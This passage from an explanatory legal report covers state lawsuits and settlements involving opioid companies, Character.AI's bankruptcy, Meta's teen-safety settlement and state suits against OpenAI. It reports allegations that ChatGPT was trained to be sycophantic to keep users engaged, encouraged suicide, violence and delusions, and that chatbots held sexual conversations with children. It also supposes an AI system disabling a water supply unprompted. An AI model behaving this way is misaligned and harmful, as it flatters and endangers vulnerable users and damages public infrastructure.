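| San Francisco, 2022 | Walgreens | Judge found the company liable; it settled for $230 million | Failure to check suspicious prescriptions |
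| Lake and Trumbull counties, Ohio, 2024 | CVS, Walgreens, Walmart | Supreme Court ruled against the counties, undercutting a $650 million award | State statute abolished nuisance claims over product sales |
| Huntington and Cabell County, 2025 | Three distributors | Appeals court revived the case | Excessive distribution can be a nuisance; the trial judge misread the distributors' duties |

### The $26 billion settlement

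Johnson & Johnson and the three distributors announced a national settlement in July 2021 and confirmed it in February 2022. The distributors agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years, and Johnson & Johnson up to $5 billion over nine. None admitted wrongdoing. The manufacturers won in Oklahoma and California between those two dates, but Johnson & Johnson still went ahead with the settlement. A win in one state did not stop the cases in others, and a single large verdict could have cost more than the settlement.

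The companies wanted to end lawsuits by local governments as well as states, so they tied the money to participation. Under the distributors' agreement, a state that joined was guaranteed only about 55% of its maximum share. It could earn the rest by persuading its counties and cities to give up their claims, or by passing a law that barred those claims. A county that refused to join received no direct share and had to win its own case. The companies could also abandon the deal if too few governments signed. Nearly all the eligible states signed, as did most of the local governments that had sued.

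Huntington and Cabell County were among those that preferred a trial. West Virginia's state government had already settled with the same distributors for $73 million, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge rules for drug distributors in opioid trial*. Faber ruled against Huntington and Cabell, but a few weeks later the distributors still agreed to pay $400 million to more than a hundred other West Virginia communities with cases pending in state court.

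The negotiators tried to avoid what had happened to the tobacco money. Governments must spend at least 85% of the settlement on responding to the opioid epidemic, including addiction treatment, overdose-reversal drugs and care for newborns exposed to opioids. Unless a state and its local governments agree on another division, 15% goes to the state, 15% to local governments and 70% to a fund for abatement. These rules are much tighter than the tobacco settlement's. But the list of approved uses is broad, and a government can often use the money to replace its existing spending on treatment, in which case patients gain nothing.

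The distributors also agreed to create an independent clearinghouse that combines their data, so that each can see when a pharmacy is buying heavily from the others. They must stop suspicious shipments as well as report them, and sales staff may not influence decisions about which orders are suspicious. Johnson & Johnson agreed to stop selling opioids and lobbying on them for ten years. The clearinghouse may be the most useful of these terms, because a court hearing a case against one distributor could not easily have ordered its competitors to share data.

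### Purdue's bankruptcy and the Sacklers

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019 under Chapter 11, which lets a company reorganise or sell itself while its managers usually stay in charge. Filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. States can still sue to enforce laws that protect the public, although they can't collect money outside the bankruptcy. But Purdue persuaded the bankruptcy judge to pause the states' cases as well, including those against its owners, the Sackler family.

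The Sacklers took about $11 billion out of Purdue between 2008 and 2016 and never filed for bankruptcy themselves. They offered to contribute about $4.3 billion to Purdue's bankruptcy plan if the court ended the civil opioid claims against them, including those of people who objected. Eight states and the District of Columbia fought the plan, and a federal judge overturned it in December 2021. The family then raised its offer to as much as $6 billion, and the nine governments dropped their opposition.

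The US Supreme Court rejected the arrangement 5–4 in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* on June 27, 2024. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that bankruptcy law frees a debtor from its debts if it makes its assets available to creditors. The Sacklers wanted the same protection without making their own assets available in that way, and the law doesn't let a court give it to them unless the people with claims against them consent. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that more than 95% of voting creditors had supported the plan and that victims would now have to wait for money they might never get.

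The states had to wait, but they obtained a better offer. In 2025 the Sacklers agreed to pay $6.5 billion to $7 billion over 15 years, with Purdue adding about $900 million, and every state joined. Creditors who don't accept the deal can still sue the family. A bankruptcy judge approved the plan that November. The plan requires the Sacklers to give up Purdue and transfers its business to a new company, Knoa Pharma, which must help address the opioid crisis. The family will probably remain very rich, especially since it can invest its money while making the payments.

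After *Harrington*, an AI company's founders and investors can't use its bankruptcy to end claims against themselves without the claimants' consent. The decision is less helpful to a state whose only claim is against the company, because the company may not have enough money left to pay the claim.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot platform Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its users talk to AI characters, some of which presented themselves as therapists or doctors. Several states had already investigated or sued the company over harm to children.

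On October 14 the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice with the court handling Character.AI's bankruptcy. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, joined them (Delaware Attorney General, *AG Jennings seeks consumer protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*, 2026). The coalition wanted any sale to protect children and users' private conversations, and reserved the right to oppose one that didn't. The company had voluntarily restricted what minors could do on the platform, but a buyer could reverse those restrictions, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's 48-page draft sale contract then left out all nine of the states' conditions.

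Bankruptcy law gave the states a way to object. A company that has promised not to transfer personal information can break that promise and sell the information only after a privacy ombudsman is appointed and the court holds a hearing. The court must also consider whether anyone has shown that the sale would break other laws, including state privacy and consumer protection statutes. *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's privacy policy, which had told users, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The US Trustee, a federal official who oversees bankruptcies, appointed an ombudsman on November 18.

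By then the company had chosen Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed in Delaware the day before, as the opening bidder for its platform. The bidder offered $10 million in cash. The sale would include chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, along with location-related data and the risk scores the company had assigned to some users. The contract didn't require the buyer to keep existing privacy protections or limit resale of the data, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. The company asked to keep the buyer's backer secret, but Judge Brendan Shannon approved the opening bid only on condition that the company name the backer. It was the investment firm Octave Advisors, according to Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

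The coalition, now 41 states and the District of Columbia, asked the court to reject these terms or at least exclude children's conversations and other sensitive data. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argued that the company was using bankruptcy to avoid consumer protection law. On December 2, Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney had won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will not receive accounts or associated data belonging to users under 18. Other users' accounts and chat histories will transfer to the buyer with the platform.

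The states' pressure probably helped get minors' accounts excluded, but the exclusion may not cover everything the states asked for. They had objected to the sale of chats that users wrote as minors, and some of those users are now adults. Other children may have given a false age when they signed up. As of early December, Shannon had not approved the sale and had scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8.

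The buyer would also get Character.AI's models, which the company trained partly on users' conversations. Jones (2026) argued in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that deleting the chats would not necessarily remove personal information from the models. The states asked Shannon to exclude models trained on sensitive data. They cited two cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had required companies to destroy models built with improperly obtained information. But those companies had agreed to the orders in settlements, so the cases are weak evidence that a bankruptcy judge would impose the same remedy over the objections of a company and its creditors.

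Character.AI is much smaller than the leading AI developers, but its case shows how bankruptcy changes what a state can obtain. States may collect little of a large penalty when they have to share the proceeds of a sale with other creditors. The buyer can usually acquire the assets free of the old company's debts, but it must obey state law when it runs the platform. Because a court must approve the sale, AGs can try to influence the terms before the buyer receives the data.

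### How the opioid rulings apply to AI developers

California has already brought a public nuisance claim against OpenAI. The Huntington decision is the most helpful opioid precedent for such a claim because the Fourth Circuit considered the distributors' continuing conduct and allowed money for abatement. California courts don't have to follow Huntington, but the state's own lead paint decision also lets a government sue over how a company promoted a dangerous product.

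The Oklahoma court's argument about control is weaker against a company that runs its own AI model. Johnson & Johnson couldn't recall a pill after a patient had swallowed it, whereas a developer can monitor a chatbot on its own servers, change it or shut it down. Such a developer is more like the Walgreens pharmacists, who could refuse each prescription. A developer that publishes its model's weights loses most of this control and could reasonably compare itself to the lead pigment makers.

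Ohio's ruling could block a public nuisance claim in states with similar product liability statutes, but an AI developer would have to be careful about relying on it. Ohio's statute defines a product as tangible property, and technology companies often argue that their software is a service. A developer that called its chatbot a product to defeat a nuisance claim would make it easier for injured users to bring product liability claims.

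Safety statutes could strengthen a state's case the way federal drug law strengthened Huntington's. If a developer broke a statutory duty to manage a serious risk, a court might treat its conduct as unreasonable without weighing the harm against the usefulness of AI. A duty only to publish a safety plan would help less, since a company could comply with it and still release a dangerous model.

Causation would often be the hardest element for the state to prove. A developer could argue, as the California manufacturers did, that the state must prove the harm came from the developer's misconduct and not from ordinary use of a legal technology. If a user committed a crime with a model's help, the developer would also blame the user, as the distributors blamed doctors and drug dealers. The state would have a stronger case if the developer's system had caused the damage without anyone instructing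 it to.

A state would also need to identify a right that the public shares. A chatbot that gives thousands of people bad advice injures each of them separately, and the Oklahoma court would probably not have called that a public nuisance. An AI system that disabled a city's water supply would fit the traditional definition much better. But if engineers restored the water before trial, there might be little left to abate, and the state would need another legal claim to recover the cost of the damage.

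## The 2026 Meta settlement over young users

On August 26, 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories $12.19 billion over ten years to settle claims that the company had designed its apps to addict teenagers and misled the public about the danger. The total rises to $17.1 billion if Meta's competitors accept similar terms. State of Delaware News' *AG Jennings announces largest Big Tech settlement in history* (2026) ranks the settlement among the largest state consumer protection settlements ever, outside the tobacco deals of the 1990s.

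The Meta settlement is a closer precedent than the cigarette or opioid cases for a state considering a case against an AI developer. Meta's product was software, which it could change at any time. Meta also had a federal defence, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, that cigarette makers and drug distributors lacked.

### What the states alleged

In 2021, the Wall Street Journal and then other newspapers reported that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers, especially girls. A bipartisan group of attorneys general investigated, and in October 2023 a coalition sued Meta in federal court in California. Nine other attorneys general sued in their own states. The federal case went to Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge who later heard Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. She was also handling thousands of related lawsuits by families, school districts and local governments.

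In their unfairness claims, the states alleged that Meta built features it knew would lead young people to use its apps compulsively. Their deception claims concerned what Meta told the public about those risks. The states also accused Meta of breaking the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law that AGs can enforce. It requires certain online services to notify parents and get their consent before collecting data from children under 13.

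The deception claims drew on Meta's internal records, some of which appear in the *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). One employee wrote that "some of our users are addicted to our products", and another called Instagram "a drug". A 2019 company presentation described addiction as common on Instagram. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, agreed under oath that Meta knew "problematic use" was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users. Yet in 2021 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had told Congress, "I don't believe the research suggests that our products are addictive." Employees' remarks are good evidence of what a company knew when it reassured the public, though they don't prove that its app causes addiction.

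Meta argued that its executives' denials that the apps were addictive could not be false, because the standard psychiatric manuals don't list social media addiction as a disorder. Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument in June 2026. The executives hadn't mentioned any diagnosis, and a jury could reasonably take them to mean that the apps weren't designed to make teenagers use them compulsively. She left the jury to decide whether that was untrue.

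The judge found it undisputed that Meta had not followed COPPA's notice and consent rules for children's data. Meta argued that the rules did not apply to it, and she left that question for trial too.

### How the states got past Section 230

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a lie about a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but not Meta. The protection also covers a publisher's usual decisions, such as which posts to show and in what order. Meta argued that the states' design claims challenged those decisions, since teenagers open Instagram to see other people's posts.

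The states replied that they were suing over Meta's own conduct. In the State AGs' *States Answer Brief* (2025), they argued that their unfairness claims did not seek to hold Meta liable as a publisher of other people's information, and that Section 230 did not bar their deception claims. The argument is strongest for deception, because a court can judge what Meta's executives told Congress and the press without holding Meta responsible for anything a user posted.

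Gonzalez Rogers accepted only part of the argument about design. In October 2024 she let most of the case proceed but found that Section 230 partly shielded Meta, the Insurance Journal's *Meta Must Face State Lawsuits Over Teen Social Media Addiction* (2024) reported. The states could base their unfairness claims only on features that alter a person's appearance in images, features related to limiting time on the apps, and Instagram's multiple-accounts function. Meta could improve a screen-time limit tool without changing how it publishes posts, whereas many of the other challenged features involved its role as a publisher. The judge also planned to tell the jury every day that it could not hold Meta liable for third-party content, according to Schrager's *Judge rejects Meta's bid to shield moderation claims under Section 230*.

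Massachusetts, which had sued in its own courts, did better. In 2026 its highest court held unanimously that Section 230 did not protect Meta from claims that its design exploited children's vulnerabilities or that it gave false assurances of safety. The commentary *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026) criticized the court for starting again from the statute's plain wording after judges elsewhere had decided more than a thousand cases under it. The disagreement matters to companies because two courts can now rule differently on the same feature.

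Meta tried to appeal Gonzalez Rogers's rulings before trial. Parties normally have to wait for a final judgment to appeal, but courts make an exception for some rulings that deny a defendant immunity from being sued. On August 10, the Ninth Circuit held in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that Section 230 is only a defence to liability. A company can raise it again after losing, so it has no automatic right to an early appeal. The court did not decide whether Gonzalez Rogers's rulings were correct, but Meta could no longer use the appeal to delay the trial, which began eight days later.

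Section 230 would probably protect an AI developer less than it protected Meta, because a chatbot composes its own replies, whereas Instagram's users wrote the posts that Meta displayed. The developer could argue that the replies merely rework a user's prompt or text that other people published. Even if a court agreed, a state could still sue over the developer's own claims about safety. States have since brought such deception claims against OpenAI.

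### What Meta agreed to do

According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the settlement sets a daily time limit and an overnight block for users under 18 that only a parent can lift. Both become stricter if other platforms agree to similar terms.

| | Guaranteed | If rivals accept equivalent terms |
|---|---|---|
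| Payments to the states over ten years | $12.19 billion | $17.1 billion |
| Default daily limit | Two hours | One hour |
| Default overnight block | Midnight to 6am | 10pm to 7am |

The two hours cover Facebook and Instagram combined, according to Platformer, a technology newsletter. Meta must also mute most notifications overnight and during school hours, stop showing teenagers how many likes a post has, and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Teenagers can choose a feed that no algorithm has personalised. Meta must answer 90% of their reports of potentially harmful content within six hours. It may not make misleading statements about its safety features.

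Gonzalez Rogers had not let the states base their unfairness claims on like counts or personalised feeds. By settling, the states therefore obtained some changes they might not have won at trial, much as they had with cigarette advertising in 1998. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan describes the result as a teen-safety framework that lawmakers had long sought but could not require.

All these limits depend on Meta knowing who is under 18. According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Meta has a year to start distinguishing children under 13, teenagers and adults to a required level of accuracy. An independent auditor, approved by Meta and a committee of up to six AG offices, will have access to the company's staff, systems and raw data. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it. The auditor's other recommendations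 are not binding.

California will receive between $1.5 billion and $2.1 billion, and Delaware up to $103 million. California's share is set aside for preventing or repairing harm to young people from social media, though its legislature and governor will decide how to spend much of it.

Texas settled with Meta separately for about $1 billion, which is apparently why Meta gave the total as $18 billion. Florida and New Mexico did not join the settlement. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the sum "peanuts", according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*.

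Gonzalez Rogers entered the judgment the day the parties filed it, and it took effect on August 27, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and no jury ruled on the states' claims.

### The terms that depend on TikTok, YouTube and Snap

Meta worried that teenagers who reached its time limit would open another app, so the settlement postpones the strictest limits until TikTok, YouTube and Snap have equivalent obligations. Those companies could take on such obligations by settling with the states, becoming subject to a state or federal law, or complying voluntarily in a way that someone can verify. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, report that the extra $4.9 billion also depends on YouTube and TikTok paying a matching amount between them.

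Within hours of the announcement, Meta published an open letter urging YouTube and TikTok to adopt the same protections. If they did, Meta would owe the states more money, but it would no longer be the only company blocking teenagers at night. The states also have a reason to press YouTube and TikTok, because if they succeeded they would collect more money from Meta and from its rivals.

Other clauses discourage side deals. A state that settles comparable claims with a competitor on easier terms must offer Meta the same terms. If Meta accepts stricter terms from one state, the other states get them within 30 days. A similar new app could end the industry-wide condition if it attracts at least five million teenagers for at least 30 minutes a day over four months. Some of Meta's promises therefore depend on what companies outside the settlement do. The cigarette makers had instead demanded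 laws to stop such companies from undercutting them.

### Why Meta settled

Meta had already lost twice in 2026. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman with products designed to keep her hooked, and awarded $6 million. Claims Journal (2026) reported that New Mexico jurors set a $375 million penalty in a case about online predators. In early August, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to abate harms to young people, a remedy like those governments had sought from opioid companies.

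Meta risked far larger penalties at the trial in Oakland. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went first and sought roughly $200 billion, according to AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*. Meta said in a court filing that the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, a figure that legal experts considered unlikely or even impossible. Penalties can reach such totals when they are counted per violation and millions of teenagers use a company's apps. A tenth of what the four states sought would have been more than Meta agreed to pay everyone in the settlement, and 25 more states were still waiting for trial.

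The testimony was also damaging. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told the jury that the company consistently put profit ahead of safety. According to TechRadar's *Meta settles its alleged social media harm case for $18B*, Mosseri had begun testifying and Zuckerberg seemed close to testifying when the parties settled. But the two sides had been negotiating for more than two years, so a wish to spare Zuckerberg from testifying can explain the timing better than the decision to settle. James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, also credited pending California legislation.

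Meta could easily afford the settlement. Its revenue in 2025 was $201 billion and its net profit about $60 billion. The guaranteed payments average $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of that revenue and 2% of that profit. If the rivals join, the annual cost rises to about 0.9% of revenue, close to the 1% in the title of Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (2026). Meta's shares closed up about 1% on the day of the announcement, according to Newsday (2026), so investors evidently did not expect the time limits to do much damage to the advertising business either.

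### What the settlement leaves undone

Under the settlement, Meta can keep infinite scroll, which loads new posts for as long as a person keeps swiping. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, named it among the features that the settlement does not address. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* criticises the settlement more broadly for leaving important engagement-maximising features on by default. For example, teenagers get a personalised feed unless they choose to switch to one without personalisation. *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, calls for more action on the data practices behind these features.

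Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation, objected that the settlement relies too heavily on parents. Her objection applies more to the new supervision tools, which help only children whose parents use them, than to the time limits, which are on from the start. Meta also agreed to identify suspected secondary accounts, but Leah Plunkett of Harvard Law School told the Harvard Gazette (*Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?*, 2026) that a determined teenager could still find a way around the rules.

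Béjar wanted Meta to commit to results, such as a measured fall in harm to young people. Most of the terms instead require particular features, so Meta could comply even if teenagers were no better off. The auditor will assess how well the measures work, but Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, pointed out that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents would then have to rely on the AGs to tell them whether the apps had become safer.

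The settlement does not end the lawsuits by individuals and school districts. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, thought Meta might succeed in moving the industry towards strict age checks but would not stop "the bleeding" from those cases.

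## Nine states' consumer protection suits over ChatGPT

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on June 1, 2026, and eight more followed on October 14. All nine rely mainly on consumer protection law, as the states did against Meta. They allege that OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety and sold a chatbot that has encouraged suicide and violence. As of early December 2026, no court had decided whether those allegations were true.

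### How a consumer protection claim works

A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer on a point that matters. Courts judge it by the overall impression it gives, so a literally true statement can be deceptive, and a warning in small print may not correct a misleading headline.

A state suing under its consumer protection law doesn't have to find customers who believed the company's statement, whereas a person suing for fraud must show that they relied on a lie and lost something as a result. The state is trying to stop a practice that could mislead anyone, so it can focus on what the company told the public. Arizona's statute, for example, applies "whether or not any person has in fact been misled, deceived or damaged thereby". This helps a state suing over ChatGPT, because few users could say which of OpenAI's safety claims they had read before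 signing up.

An unfairness claim doesn't require a misleading statement. Florida's courts have used two tests. Under the older one, the practice must conflict with settled public policy and also be unethical, oppressive or seriously harmful to consumers. The newer one is the federal test, which weighs injury that consumers couldn't avoid against the practice's benefits. The federal test is harder to meet in a case about ChatGPT because OpenAI can point to the chatbot's usefulness to millions of people.

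A state that wins can get an injunction and civil penalties without proving that anyone lost money. It can also ask for restitution, which returns money to consumers, or disgorgement, which takes away the company's gains. Both usually require evidence linking the money to the illegal practice.

### How courts count violations

Civil penalties depend on how many violations a judge finds, and the choice of what to count can matter more than the amount per violation. In January 2020, a San Diego judge found that Johnson & Johnson had misled doctors and patients about the risks of its pelvic mesh implants. He counted misleading communications, such as brochures and printed instructions, and found 153,351 violations of California's unfair competition law and 121,844 of its false advertising law. Each law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, and the judge chose half of that:

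(153,351 + 121,844) × $1,250 = $343,993,750

In 2022 a California appeals court struck the penalties against Johnson & Johnson for conversations between its sales staff and doctors, because the state had no evidence of what the staff said in each one. That left 241,630 violations and a penalty of $302,037,500. The court rejected the company's argument that the penalty was unconstitutionally large.

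A state suing OpenAI would have less trouble proving what ChatGPT told people, since its conversations are mostly in writing. The state would still need to obtain the logs and show that each conversation it counted as a violation involved an illegal practice.

Florida's law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The statute doesn't define what counts as one violation, so the possible total varies enormously. The violation counts below are hypothetical.

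| What the court counts | Illustrative number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each misleading advertisement | 100 | $1 million |
| Each child under 13 whose data OpenAI collected without a parent's consent | 20,000 | $200 million |
| Each Florida user who saw a misleading safety claim | 2 million | $20 billion |

A judge would probably set the penalty well below the maximum if there were millions of violations, partly because the US Constitution forbids excessive fines. Other states limit how violations are counted. Iowa allows up to $40,000 per violation, but its statute doesn't treat conduct as several violations merely because the company repeated it to more than one person.

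### From warning letters to lawsuits

On August 25, 2025, a bipartisan coalition of 44 attorneys general (AGs) wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and several other companies about chatbots holding sexual conversations with children. They cited internal Meta documents that had permitted the company's chatbots to flirt with children as young as eight, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). In a second bipartisan letter in December, AGs demanded better quality control and stronger safeguards for vulnerable users (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children*, 2025).

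Letters like these don't oblige a company to do anything, but a company that received a detailed warning will find it harder to argue later that it couldn't have known about a danger. In Florida, that bears directly on whether a violation was wilful.

States sued smaller chatbot companies first. In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character Technologies, alleging that its Character.AI app targeted children and led to self-harm, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Suits against the company may now recover little money because it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

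The 42-state investigation of OpenAI, which became public in June 2026, gave the states a way to compel answers. New York's subpoena asked for records on advertising, which could help prove deception, and on efforts to keep users engaged, which could help prove unfairness. Florida had sued or was about to when the investigation became public, and did not wait for the coalition to finish.

### Florida's complaint

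Florida's AG, James Uthmeier, filed the case in rural Highlands County with help from the private law firm Keller Postman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman. One of the entities is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent, which Florida holds responsible for the group's safety policies. Suing the whole group makes it harder for OpenAI to avoid a judgment by blaming a different subsidiary. A penalty against the Foundation could also come out of charitable assets.

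The complaint has ten counts, and the first four are under the state's consumer protection statute.

Count I alleges that OpenAI engaged in unfair practices by offering ChatGPT without adequate safety testing or age checks and by building in features that encourage compulsive use. Florida also objects to the chatbot presenting itself as having human emotions. Harm to children is the part of this count that most easily fits the newer unfairness test, because a young child can't be expected to recognise and avoid the risk.

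*Count II* alleges unconscionable practices. Florida courts normally use unconscionability to strike down one-sided contracts, looking for a lack of meaningful choice and terms that unreasonably favour one side. ChatGPT's users can't negotiate its terms. But to show that the terms are unreasonable, Florida points to misleading safety claims and missing safeguards, which aren't contract terms. This looks like the weakest of the four counts.

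*Count III, deception.* Florida says OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, properly tested and able to handle complex tasks. It quotes advertisements in which ChatGPT helps to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and complains that they don't mention errors. As evidence that ChatGPT is unreliable, it cites a study led by European broadcasters that found errors in about 45% of AI answers about the news. That study covered several chatbots and only one kind of question, so it is weak evidence of how well ChatGPT helps to run a business. OpenAI can also reply that ChatGPT displays a notice that it can make mistakes.

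In the most unusual part of its deception count, Florida argues that ChatGPT's use of "I" and emotional language amounts to a false claim that it has human characteristics. OpenAI will presumably answer that it tells users they are talking to an AI. That answer is less persuasive for children or people in a mental health crisis if the company knew they were likely to become attached to the chatbot anyway.

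*Count IV, children's data.* COPPA, the federal children's privacy law that the states also used against Meta, applies to a general-audience service only if the service actually knows it is collecting a child's data. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT and that they can get an account by entering a false date of birth. Knowing that some children lie about their age isn't obviously the same as knowing that a particular user is a child. Florida's case would be stronger if OpenAI's records showed that its systems had identified young users and kept collecting their data. Florida is suing under state law rather than COPPA, treating a breach of the federal act as an unfair practice.

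In Counts V and VI, for negligence and gross negligence, Florida alleges that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care in designing and testing ChatGPT and consciously disregarded a serious danger. It seeks damages for harm to the state and its residents.

Counts VII and VIII are product liability claims for defective design and failure to warn. Florida doesn't need to prove carelessness in the usual sense, but it has to persuade the court that ChatGPT is a product. The state argues that ordinary users wouldn't expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm, and that OpenAI could have built a safer one.

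Count IX, for fraud, is the only count that doesn't name Altman. It rests on a statement in OpenAI's marketing that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". Unlike a consumer protection claim, fraud requires Florida to prove that OpenAI knew the statement was false and that people relied on it. In places the state alleges only that OpenAI knew "or should have known", which is enough for penalties under the consumer statute but not for fraud.

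Count X of Florida's suit alleges public nuisance and asks for money and court orders to abate harm to public health. OpenAI is likely to cite a 2001 Florida appeals court decision that threw out Miami-Dade County's suit against gun makers. The county had asked the courts to order safer designs and declare the companies' business methods a nuisance. The judges saw this as an attempt to regulate guns through litigation. Florida's attorney general has wider authority than a county, but the same objection applies to asking a judge to order changes to a chatbot's design.

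The last six counts let Florida seek damages on several legal theories, but they raise disputes about causation and the state's right to recover for other people's injuries. The deception count is the most secure because a court could decide it largely from OpenAI's statements and internal records.

### The claims against Sam Altman

In 2008, a Florida appeals court held that corporate officers can be personally liable under the state's consumer protection statute if they took a direct part in the wrongdoing. An executive's position alone doesn't create liability for a company's deception, so Florida alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features to release and controlled the company's safety policies.

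Florida's main example is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The state alleges that OpenAI moved the launch up to the day before an expected Google announcement and compressed months of safety testing into one week, and that Altman overruled staff who asked for more time. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model agree with users too readily. Florida links the model to several suicides and other tragedies.

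Florida also accuses Altman of misleading OpenAI's board. The state alleges that he assured directors in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4, and that they later learned the panel hadn't approved some of them. This may help show what kind of manager Altman was, but misleading directors is different from misleading consumers.

Much of this part of the complaint comes from press reports, especially an April 2026 *New Yorker* article, and from testimony in other lawsuits. Florida will need its own witnesses or documents to prove these allegations at trial. If the state wins, Altman could personally owe penalties, even if he left OpenAI or the company went bankrupt. Whether or not the state wins, Altman, as a defendant, must answer its questions under oath and produce documents.

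Florida is separately conducting a criminal investigation. Prosecutors began it after reading conversations between ChatGPT and Phoenix Ikner, the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

### The eight suits of October 14

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued on the same day. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the attorneys general coordinated the cases, used the same outside lawyers and filed long passages of identical text. But each state filed separately in one of its own courts. Arizona, for example, filed in Maricopa County, and West Virginia filed in Mason County.

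Iowa began preparing almost six months earlier, on April 29, when its AG's office asked a state council to approve hiring the law firm Kibler Fowler & Cave on a contingency fee. The Iowa Attorney General's *Retention of Special Counsel* (2026) said the case would involve a great deal of work and new claims that no court had yet decided. Eight states share a legal team, so each can afford a case that few of them would have brought alone. But because their complaints also share text, if OpenAI defeats an argument in one court, it can try the same response in the other seven.

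All eight states' AGs except Arizona's are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a Platformer report. Florida's AG is also a Republican. The lawsuits don't necessarily indicate that Democratic AGs are less concerned about ChatGPT, since the 2025 letters had support from both parties and the multistate investigation is much larger than this group.

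The central claim in all eight cases is that OpenAI promised safety it didn't deliver. The states give examples of ChatGPT encouraging delusions, helping people plan violence and giving dangerous medical advice. They say OpenAI trained it to be agreeable so that people would trust it and keep using it. They also call other parts of OpenAI's public image misleading, including its nonprofit origins and the age ratings of 12+ or 13+ it gave its app. A parent might well rely on an age rating, but it seems less likely that many people chose ChatGPT because a nonprofit used to run the company.

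The suits make different allegations. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or friends. Montana adds claims under its privacy law. Idaho accuses OpenAI of creating "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). That allegation is highly unusual in a consumer protection case, and Idaho probably doesn't need it to win.

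The eight states' complaints also cover AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on computers on their own, which Florida's original complaint did not. In August, Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird had led 15 states in demanding that OpenAI explain the Hugging Face hack, according to her office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Iowa's lawsuit has a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents.

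The states want court orders changing how ChatGPT works, along with civil penalties and damages. Some also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving AI models unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A judge would struggle to write such an order because researchers have no agreed test for alignment, and courts generally avoid injunctions that leave a company unable to tell whether it is complying.

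### OpenAI's answers and likely defences

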